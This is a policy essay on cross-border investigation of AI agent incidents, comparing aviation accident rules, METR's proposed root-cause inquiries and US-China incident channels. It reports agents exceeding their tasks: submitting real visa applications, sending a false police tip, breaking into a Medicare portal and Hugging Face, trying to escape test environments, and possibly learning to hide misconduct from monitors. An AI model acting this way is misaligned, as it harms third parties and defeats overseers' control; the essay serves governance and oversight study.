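On 16 October 2026 America's standards institute NIST, National Security Agency and cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set for the task or for human oversight, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The limits may be implicit, and an event can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. A control near-miss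 is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In Hoefer's view, this looks like a control incident, but California's law would not require a report.

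The word "uninstructed" could make the definition hard to apply early in an investigation. The agencies exclude actions directed by the operator or by an attacker, so an agent that followed instructions planted on a web page would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. In the hospital case, nobody could apply this test until someone had read the transcript and looked for an attacker. A reporting law based on the definition should therefore require a first report when an agent crosses a boundary, and let the developer correct the reported cause later.

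The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. These steps would produce records that a foreign investigator could request, but they are voluntary, and incident reports go to the three agencies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, has gone further, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force has assigned an official to design the disclosure process.

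Detection was slow in another of Anthropic's cases, as it had been with Medicare. In July, a model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia. The company found out in late September and told the police in early October.

Australia can still choose how to define an incident. Reuters has reported that the government plans mandatory breach reporting and a new regulator, and HeadTopics has reported that the plans include safety standards and criminal penalties. The 2027 legislation would cover another case like the Medicare break-in if it used a version of the control-incident definition, but not if it copied California's.

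### Which incidents other governments need to know about

A broad definition would produce more reports than governments could usefully share. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through them in order and chooses "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, or "discard" if neither is necessary.

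Gomez and colleagues did not test the criteria on any of the break-ins of summer 2026. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the Medicare case, using information public by late November.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a cause, and how certain is that? | Yes, on OpenAI's own account |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use? | No |
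| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Depends on what "lose control" means |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | Possibly, with OpenAI's other Australian cases |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised type of harm, and is it at level 4 or 5 of a five-level scale? | Unauthorised access, with an impact rated "low" |
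| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Apparently not, once the portal was offline |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? | Yes |

The result depends on what counts as loss of control under the third criterion. If a developer loses control whenever its agent enters a system without permission, the Medicare break-in should have gone straight to "escalate". If the developer must also be unable to stop the agent, the incident continues to the eighth criterion and becomes an "alert". The tests by Gomez and colleagues favour the narrower reading. They rated one case only an "alert", despite listing it under loss of control, in which a coding agent publicly attacked, without instructions, a software maintainer who had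 rejected its work.

An "alert" rating seems about right for the Medicare incident. The known damage was small, but Australia needed to check its logs, and other governments needed to know that OpenAI's agents might have entered their websites. The rating could change after a finding about the wider pattern, because the fourth criterion lets an assessor add up the harm from related incidents. EU financial rules already require banks to combine incidents with the same root cause, whereas SB 53 refers to "a single incident".

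Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten other cases and variations of them. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard", but acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the cases differently. In a separate summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado stress that the criteria work only if the person applying them has the necessary data. Until OpenAI's email, Australian officials could not answer the first question. Only OpenAI could have applied the criteria in August, and developers have the least incentive to report.

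### How evidence crosses borders

If Australian police opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare break-in, they could ask for OpenAI's transcript through mutual legal assistance, the process by which one state gathers evidence for another. The Australian attorney-general's department would send the request to the US Department of Justice, whose lawyers would check it and, if necessary, ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the records. In 2013 an American presidential review group estimated that such requests took about ten months on average. After that long, many developers would no longer have the records.

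The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has about 80 parties, including the United States and Australia, deals with this problem. Before sending a full request for assistance, a party can ask another to have data preserved quickly, and the data must then remain available for at least 60 days. Each party runs a 24-hour contact point. In the hospital case, state C could use this procedure on the first morning to preserve the cloud firm's traffic records and the developer's transcript.

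These powers are for criminal investigations, and the Australian police had not opened one. Intent is also a problem with AI agents, because the main American hacking law, as Fischer and Presta note, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Police can ask for records without proving intent, and an unexplained login with a stolen password is a good reason to suspect a crime. But once the developer says its agent acted without instructions, the home state may doubt that there was a crime to investigate.

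An agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024, also lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American communications and data storage firms. It does not let them target American citizens or companies. Australian police could use it to pursue a customer in Sydney who had misused an agent, but not to investigate OpenAI.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend similar cooperation to more states. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it gained 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, including the EU, China and Russia but not the United States. The convention comes into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and it was still far from that number at the end of 2025. It would not immediately help an affected state obtain records from an American developer.

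Financial regulators have a faster way to share evidence that does not require a crime. Since 2002, more than 120 securities regulators have signed a memorandum on sharing it. To join, a regulator must show that its country's law lets it obtain records for a foreign counterpart and pass them on. The memorandum is not legally binding, but regulators routinely use it to trace trades and bank accounts across borders. It is probably the best precedent for cooperation on AI incidents, because each country kept its own regulator and rules.

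Parts of such a system already exist. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. In the United States, a 2006 law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use its investigative powers on behalf of foreign agencies in cases of fraud, deception and similar practices. The FTC has long treated poor data security as an unfair practice, so it could arguably help investigate a break-in by an AI agent. The law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

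National AI safety institutes could supply the technical skill. Christoph lists ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network coordinates methods for evaluating models. It has no power to obtain transcripts, but its members could analyse any that a regulator obtained. China is not a member, so the network would not help with an incident involving a Chinese developer.

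### Definitions, borders and small states

Critics object that regulators with different definitions will disagree about what to share. This is the easiest problem to solve, because regulators could use a common form to record facts such as the time, the systems entered and the model version, whatever each law calls the event. EU financial rules show that thresholds can also be specific without being extreme. Their criteria for a major incident include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or reaches two or more member states. A more serious weakness is that the definitions used by the EU and the three American states all require harm in most cases, so regulators that agreed on such a definition could still miss break-ins that didn't cause that harm.

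National regulators have some power beyond their borders. The EU can fine an American company for a false answer without sending anyone to California. But a fine deters lying only if the regulator has some chance of detecting the lie, and the AI Office cannot search a company's American servers for records the company has left out. The office has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The 50 petabytes of records that OpenAI was reviewing come to more than a petabyte for each of them. To check thoroughly, the EU would need help from American authorities, who may not want to expose an American company to a European fine.

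Small states have the hardest time getting companies to open their records, because a company that earns €10 million a year in a country may prefer leaving that market to opening them. Neighbouring states could make joint demands, or a small state could ask the EU to include its questions in a request under Article 91. The AI Office could include them only if they concerned compliance with EU law. If an agent broke into a hospital in Kenya and affected nothing in Europe, the AI Office would have little reason to respond under the Commission official's reading of the Act, and Kenya would have to rely on the United States or on the developer.

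## The case for independent accident investigators

A regulator who obtains a transcript from OpenAI may use it to fine the company, so the company's lawyers have good reason to answer narrowly. Supporters of independent accident investigation want investigators who do not punish to question the company first. They think the urgent need is to learn why agents misbehave, and that engineers will explain their mistakes more freely to such investigators. A published explanation would also help countries such as Kenya, which have little power over a developer but may have hospitals that use the same model.

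Much of the evidence for this view comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The American aviation regulator started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

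### What the aviation rules require

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency for civil aviation. Under Article 26, a state must open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has an accident in its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect, as ICAO's *Accident Investigation* explains. Annex 13 to the convention contains the detailed rules, which allow that state to delegate the inquiry to another.

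Four other states have a right to take part: those where the aircraft is registered, where the airline is based, where the aircraft was designed and where it was manufactured. Each may appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must share what they know and may not comment publicly on the inquiry's progress without the leading state's consent.

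States whose citizens died have weaker rights. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, their experts may visit the scene, see the factual information that the state leading the investigation releases, and receive the final report.

The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. It does not apportion blame or liability, which courts and regulators can do in separate proceedings. To keep people willing to talk to investigators, Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions for any other purpose. A state may release them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

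American law bars the public release of cockpit voice recordings, but Flying's *NTSB* reports that people used AI to recreate cockpit audio from a crashed UPS cargo plane. They worked from sound-spectrum images in the public files of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The NTSB then blocked public access to its files. Anyone who publishes technical extracts from an AI agent's transcript could likewise reveal more than they intend.

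The leading state should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, the state must issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. Before publishing the final report, it sends a draft to the participating states, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must either amend the draft to reflect their comments or, if a state asks, attach that state's comments.

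The state leading an investigation can delay everyone else by publishing nothing, so the current edition of Annex 13 lets another participant ask for its consent to release a statement about safety problems. If the leading state doesn't reply within 30 days, that participant should release the statement after coordinating with the others, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA).

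### Who would do what after an agent incident

No treaty assigns these roles for AI agents. The table shows the nearest equivalents and applies them to the invented hospital case.

| Role in aviation | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence, which leads | The affected state | C |
| State of the operator | The state where the company running the agent is based | A |
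| State of design | The state where the model's developer is based | A |
| State of manufacture | The state of the company that combined the model with its tools | A |
| State of registry | None, because states do not register agents as they do aircraft | None |
| State whose citizens were harmed | The same | Any state whose citizens' files the agent copied |

State B, which hosts the servers, has no special role in the table, but Annex 13 requires any state to supply relevant information when the leading state asks for it. A similar duty would cover the cloud firm's records.

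Under these rules, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry. An American accredited representative would have taken part, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Australia would have had a right to all the relevant evidence they held, which would have been much better than a video call with the company's security staff.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to the location of the evidence. The wreckage and flight recorders from a crash on land are usually in the state that leads the inquiry, whereas the transcript and model involved in an agent incident are usually in the home state. An AI version of Annex 13 would therefore be of limited use unless the home state had both the legal power and a duty to get those records from the developer.

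An aircraft crashes in one place, but an agent could break into hospitals in 12 countries, and each state could claim the right to lead the investigation. The 12 could use their power to delegate and ask one of them, or a neutral state with more expertise, to investigate for all.

The deadlines would also need to change so that they run from discovery, because thirty days after the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had not yet found it. Developers would need a separate duty to search for incidents.

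### What GovAI recommends

GovAI published seven recommendations for legislators on 18 September 2026, drawing on gaps in American state laws and the EU's rules. It wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and fell below California's reporting threshold. A law that followed both recommendations would make it much clearer whether a developer had to report such an attack.

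The third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Annex 13 similarly requires states to investigate accidents and, for larger aircraft, "serious incidents" in which an accident very nearly happened. Near misses are harder to identify for AI agents. Two aircraft that pass 50 metres apart have obviously come close to colliding, but an agent that reads a settings file on a government server might have been one command away from accessing patient records or far from being able to.

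GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of attributing an action to an agent, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Aviation settled both matters long ago with registration marks and flight recorders. The law requires flight data recorders to store dozens of measurements against a common clock. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. A preservation rule could have required OpenAI to record the time of each action from the start.

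Its sixth recommendation is to try out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. The last is to make developers plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so and share the lessons across the industry. This goes further than aviation, where investigators can only recommend changes. Under Annex 13, a state that receives a safety recommendation must say within 90 days what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

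### What a root-cause inquiry needs to see

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

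METR wants investigators to ask what happened and then why. They would first examine the models, the conditions, the safeguards and the agents' reasoning, and consider whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find out why the incident happened, they would look for training runs that had reinforced the behaviour, and they would judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first reports to give the public the basic facts sooner, much like the 30-day report in aviation.

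To answer these questions, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

The first item was impossible in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had closed off access to the main model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was a natural reaction to legal and public pressure, but the model was "a tremendously useful scientific artifact". Air accident law treats wreckage as evidence and requires the state leading the investigation to protect it. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer withdraw a dangerous model but not delete it, and would give investigators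 a secure place to test it.

Complete transcripts were also hard to get, even from a company that was trying to help. Cotra said that the set available on the investigators' first two visits covered only about 30 per cent of the agents that had used the message board. The investigators discovered this through a random check of messages. They later ran the same check on the larger set, from which they worked out most of the story. Without the first check, they might have published an account based on such a partial set.

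Searching the training data is most useful for finding the cause of an incident. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 training runs and finds 300 in which an agent tried to break out of its test environment. If the agents earned a high score in 200 of the 300, training probably encouraged the behaviour. If they earned a high score in only five of the 300, investigators should look elsewhere for the cause. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report says that some training runs did reinforce attacks on infrastructure or attempts to break out. Outsiders have not tested that account because their investigation did not cover training.

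METR would also like ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. These tests would provide the most direct evidence of cause. But retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer might offer the test only on a smaller model, which may not behave the same way.

### Who could demand that access in the United States

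METR cannot demand any of this. Cotra said it has no formal authority to investigate and does so only under contract with companies that want to work with it.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI write in a Guardian article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no American government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, everyone who examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Police and state attorneys general can demand records when they suspect that someone has broken the law, but their task is to build a case. Congressional committees can subpoena a company's documents, and the FTC can order companies to supply information, even when they don't suspect a crime, but neither has the specific job of finding out why an AI agent misbehaved.

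Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. The investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would allow investigations only after a clearly defined trigger, limit each one to the incident, legally protect some confidential information, and put one agency in charge to avoid duplication.

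The proposal concerns American law, but it would also help affected countries abroad. When an American-built aircraft crashes in another country, the NTSB normally appoints an accredited representative and gathers information from the manufacturer. An American AI investigator could have done the same for Australia. But because so many leading developers are American, it would take part in nearly every inquiry, and other countries might come to see it as a defender of American companies.

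### When the leading state is implicated

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 with two missiles shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Because the crash happened on its territory, Iran then led the inquiry into an act by its own armed forces.

Annex 13 gave other states some access. Ukraine, as the state of registry and of the operator, and the United States, as the state of design and manufacture, could appoint accredited representatives. French investigators read the recorders in Paris in July 2020, about six months after the crash. But the recordings could not show why an air defence crew had fired. The Iranian military held the evidence about that decision, and Iran's civil investigators largely repeated its account.

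Their final report, in March 2021, said that an operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target after an error in aligning the missile unit. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, objected that the report did not explain the underlying causes, including why Iran had left its airspace open while expecting an American attack. That June, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack and held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, but it had no access to the evidence in Iran.

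An AI treaty that put the affected state in charge of the investigation would avoid part of this problem, because the developer's government would not be investigating its own company. But PS752 shows that a right to take part in an inquiry is of little use when the decisive evidence belongs to someone outside the inquiry's reach. The same problem would arise if the home state's armed forces had been running the agent, and a treaty modelled on rules for civil aircraft would probably exempt them. The affected state can also have something to hide. For example, a health ministry that left a known flaw unfixed for years might prefer a report that focuses on the agent.

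### When other states dispute the evidence

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the inquiry, but it was fighting a war in the area and was a possible suspect, so within a week it delegated the inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board. The Netherlands also had a stake in the outcome, but it had no forces in the conflict.

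Separatists handed the recorders to Malaysian officials, and British specialists read them and found no sign of tampering. Fighting kept the Dutch investigators away from the wreckage until November. In October 2015 they concluded that a warhead carried by a Buk missile had exploded beside the cockpit, and that the missile had been launched from somewhere within an area of about 320 square kilometres. They also said that Ukraine had had enough reason to close its airspace, but did not say who had fired the missile. Russia, which had taken part in the inquiry, disputed the findings, and the missile's Russian manufacturer argued that the missile was an older type launched from a different site.

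Assigning blame took much longer. After a separate criminal investigation, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence in November 2022. In May 2025 the 36-state ICAO Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states. It ruled on the evidence and arguments the governments submitted, and did not carry out its own investigation of the crash. Russia rejected the decision and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

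The technical report took 15 months and the Council's decision almost 11 years. If the Dutch Safety Board had also had to decide who was guilty, airlines would have waited far longer for its advice about flying over war zones. This is good evidence for keeping investigations separate from decisions about guilt. It is weaker evidence that investigators can manage without a suspected state's help, because the Dutch had wreckage, missile fragments and recorders that Russia did not control. After an agent incident, the equivalent material is mostly on the developer's computers.

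An investigation may also uncover a crime. Annex 13 requires investigators who suspect deliberate interference to alert the security authorities at once. AI incident investigators would need a similar rule for cases where they find that an attacker planted instructions for the agent, so that police could secure evidence while the technical work continued.

### Goodwill, compulsion and candour

Investigators who need a developer's permission may soften their findings, as Wijk and colleagues partly acknowledged. Politicians have objected to OpenAI's terms on this ground. In a letter, Representative Casar's office complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter saying that OpenAI may have limited the audit. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents'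 behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators' work but pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to invite them, or anyone, next time. If companies would not offer access like the NTSB's, the reader wanted the law to require it.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that compulsion would make companies less candid. The 30 per cent set of transcripts gives this argument some support. A company answering a legal order for records "relating to the intrusion" could have supplied only those transcripts. OpenAI's researchers instead explained how they had chosen the set, helped to show that it was incomplete and produced a better one. A legal order obtains only the records it describes, and in the first days of an incident nobody outside the company knows which records to ask for.

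Experience in aviation suggests that people can be candid even when the law requires them to report, as long as they do not expect punishment. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers, but promised confidentiality and immunity for most mistakes. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the legal duty and how much from the immunity.

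However, a company that fears a large fine is in a different position from a pilot who fears losing a licence. Protecting individual engineers who speak to investigators carries little risk, but protecting the company could let it escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses this by pairing a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The London experts whose discussion The Future Society summarised left open whether a disclosure should automatically trigger regulatory action or only add to the evidence.

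A reasonable compromise would require the developer to preserve and produce transcripts, models and training data, which regulators could still obtain through their own powers. What an engineer told investigators about a bad decision could not be used in any case against that engineer. The NTSB already works roughly this way: it can issue subpoenas, and American law keeps its conclusions about cause, though not all of its factual material, out of lawsuits for damages.

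Investigators would need technical skill as well as legal powers. Cotra warned that naive oversight could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing companies to stop testing their models for hacking skills. She also worried about officials in Washington who wanted to punish the model itself. Developers can use transcripts to detect misconduct, but training a model to avoid whatever the detector catches may teach it to conceal the misconduct, which would make transcripts less reliable for later investigators. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart employ some people who understand this, but Cotra noted that governments cannot pay very much. A new investigator would compete for staff with the companies it investigated.

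## The case for direct channels between governments and voluntary disclosure

Some people prefer arrangements that need neither inspectors nor new laws, because Congress has not created an accident investigator for AI and no foreign government could make China create one. Under these arrangements, a government that learned of an incident would warn its counterpart directly, while developers would notify victims and let outside auditors check their controls.

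One argument for direct channels and voluntary disclosure is that rival powers will not open their leading laboratories to each other. The transcripts an inspector would want to read also show how well a model can hack, which is what a rival would most like to know. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the US and China to exchange technical practices and keep subjects such as export controls and access to American models out of the talks.

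The other argument is speed. Wijk and colleagues took four weeks to investigate and publish, but a government whose power grid has just failed may have only hours to decide whether another state is attacking it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A message that the intruder is a company's agent, and that the company is shutting it down, could persuade the affected government to wait. The sender would not have to prove the cause or the cost of the damage, because the affected government could easily reverse a decision to wait a few hours.

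### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would also establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

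China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the White House had written "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The difference could matter because Trump has since ordered officials to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If that definition covers only the most powerful systems, China could count a break-in by an ordinary agent as an "AI incident" when the United States would not count it as an "SI incident".

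The two governments also describe the purpose differently. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman presented the wider dialogue as part of a stable relationship between the two countries and said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI globally (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). If China values the direct channel mainly as a sign of good relations, it may be tempted to suspend it when relations are bad.

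Neither text defines an incident. Two specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet only Triolo's threshold.

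It is also unclear who would send and receive the messages. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent set up the dialogue with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Both men handle economic relations, and neither runs a team that could read server logs at any hour. Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds.

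Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. As far as public reports show, neither government had said by late November that the incident channel was working or that anyone had used it.

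In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller arrangement in which American and Chinese officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what happened. The consultations come closest to verification, because the affected state could compare the other government's account with its own logs and ask about the differences.

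### The White House Accord and company disclosure

Four days after announcing the channel, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
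- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord imposes no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even without a new law, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that signed and then did nothing, because it can pursue firms whose public promises mislead consumers.

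An outside auditor could be useful before an incident. If OpenAI's monitoring had missed an agent's break-in for weeks, an auditor testing that monitoring might have found the weakness. But Business Standard notes that the Accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so one company could commission a far easier audit than another. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules.

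The larger problem for an affected state is that the four promises concern a company's controls, not any particular incident. They do not require the company to tell a hospital abroad that an agent has copied the hospital's files. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the company does not have to let the hospital's government read the audit.

Companies' own disclosure rules come mostly from software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's owner privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the owner 90 days to fix one. OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software, published in 2025, leaves the timetable open by default. These rules work less well for a company whose agent has already used a flaw to break into a system than for a researcher who has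 only found one, because the system's owner needs to search for damage immediately and the company has an interest in how the incident is made public.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in 2025 under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This may help one developer avoid another's mistake, but it does not inform the affected state. The EU's voluntary code sets reporting deadlines in days, but the reports go to the AI Office. Developers could make a simple improvement by promising to notify the victim and its government within, say, 72 hours of finding an intrusion, even if they could not yet explain it.

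### Agreements that worked without inspectors

Supporters of direct channels can point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s, their warships and aircraft had followed each other closely, aimed weapons at one another and sometimes collided. The agreement required crews to stop simulating attacks on the other side's ships, and ships on surveillance to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Each side had to warn of dangerous activities on the high seas, normally three to five days in advance. After a collision, the two navies exchanged information through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review complaints.

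Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement, although they did not stop, and the navies kept consulting each other through most of the tense early 1980s. The agreement created no inspectorate or court, so this is good evidence that rivals can manage incidents without an outside investigator.

But the navies had two advantages that governments dealing with AI agents lack. Both crews were present at a near-collision, so each side had its own photographs, radar tracks and witnesses, and neither could easily invent a different version of events. After an agent incident, the developer holds most of the evidence. Each navy also expected to be the accuser in some incidents and the accused in others, which gave both a reason to keep the rules. Nearly all the publicly known break-ins of 2026 involved American developers, so China would gain more from receiving notices than the United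 States would.

Hotlines are an even simpler precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. They chose text over speech because it left less room for misunderstanding.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without the message, the Soviet Union might have thought that the United States was entering the war. The message was useful long before anyone had finished an inquiry, because Soviet leaders did not need to know why Israel had attacked the ship. However, they could also check what Johnson told them, since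 Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft turned towards Egypt. Beijing would have no similar way to check what an AI agent was doing inside an American company.

American experience with China is less encouraging. The two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the model for Godek and Elmgren's proposal, in 1998. Three years later, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss it. China suspended meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed 20 months later, in April 2024. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.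 Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit, but one side can still easily stop them.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange warnings about cyber incidents through the centres that handle their nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia continued to deny any involvement, and the exchange did not establish who was responsible.

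States have also agreed on a norm about accusations. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote that accusations of wrongful cyber acts by states "should be substantiated", and that tracing an activity to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. This is sensible advice for an affected state, because a login from an American cloud server does not show that the American government was responsible.

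The norm is voluntary, though, and does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. The norm also concerns accusations against states, so it offers little guidance when an affected state blames a company.

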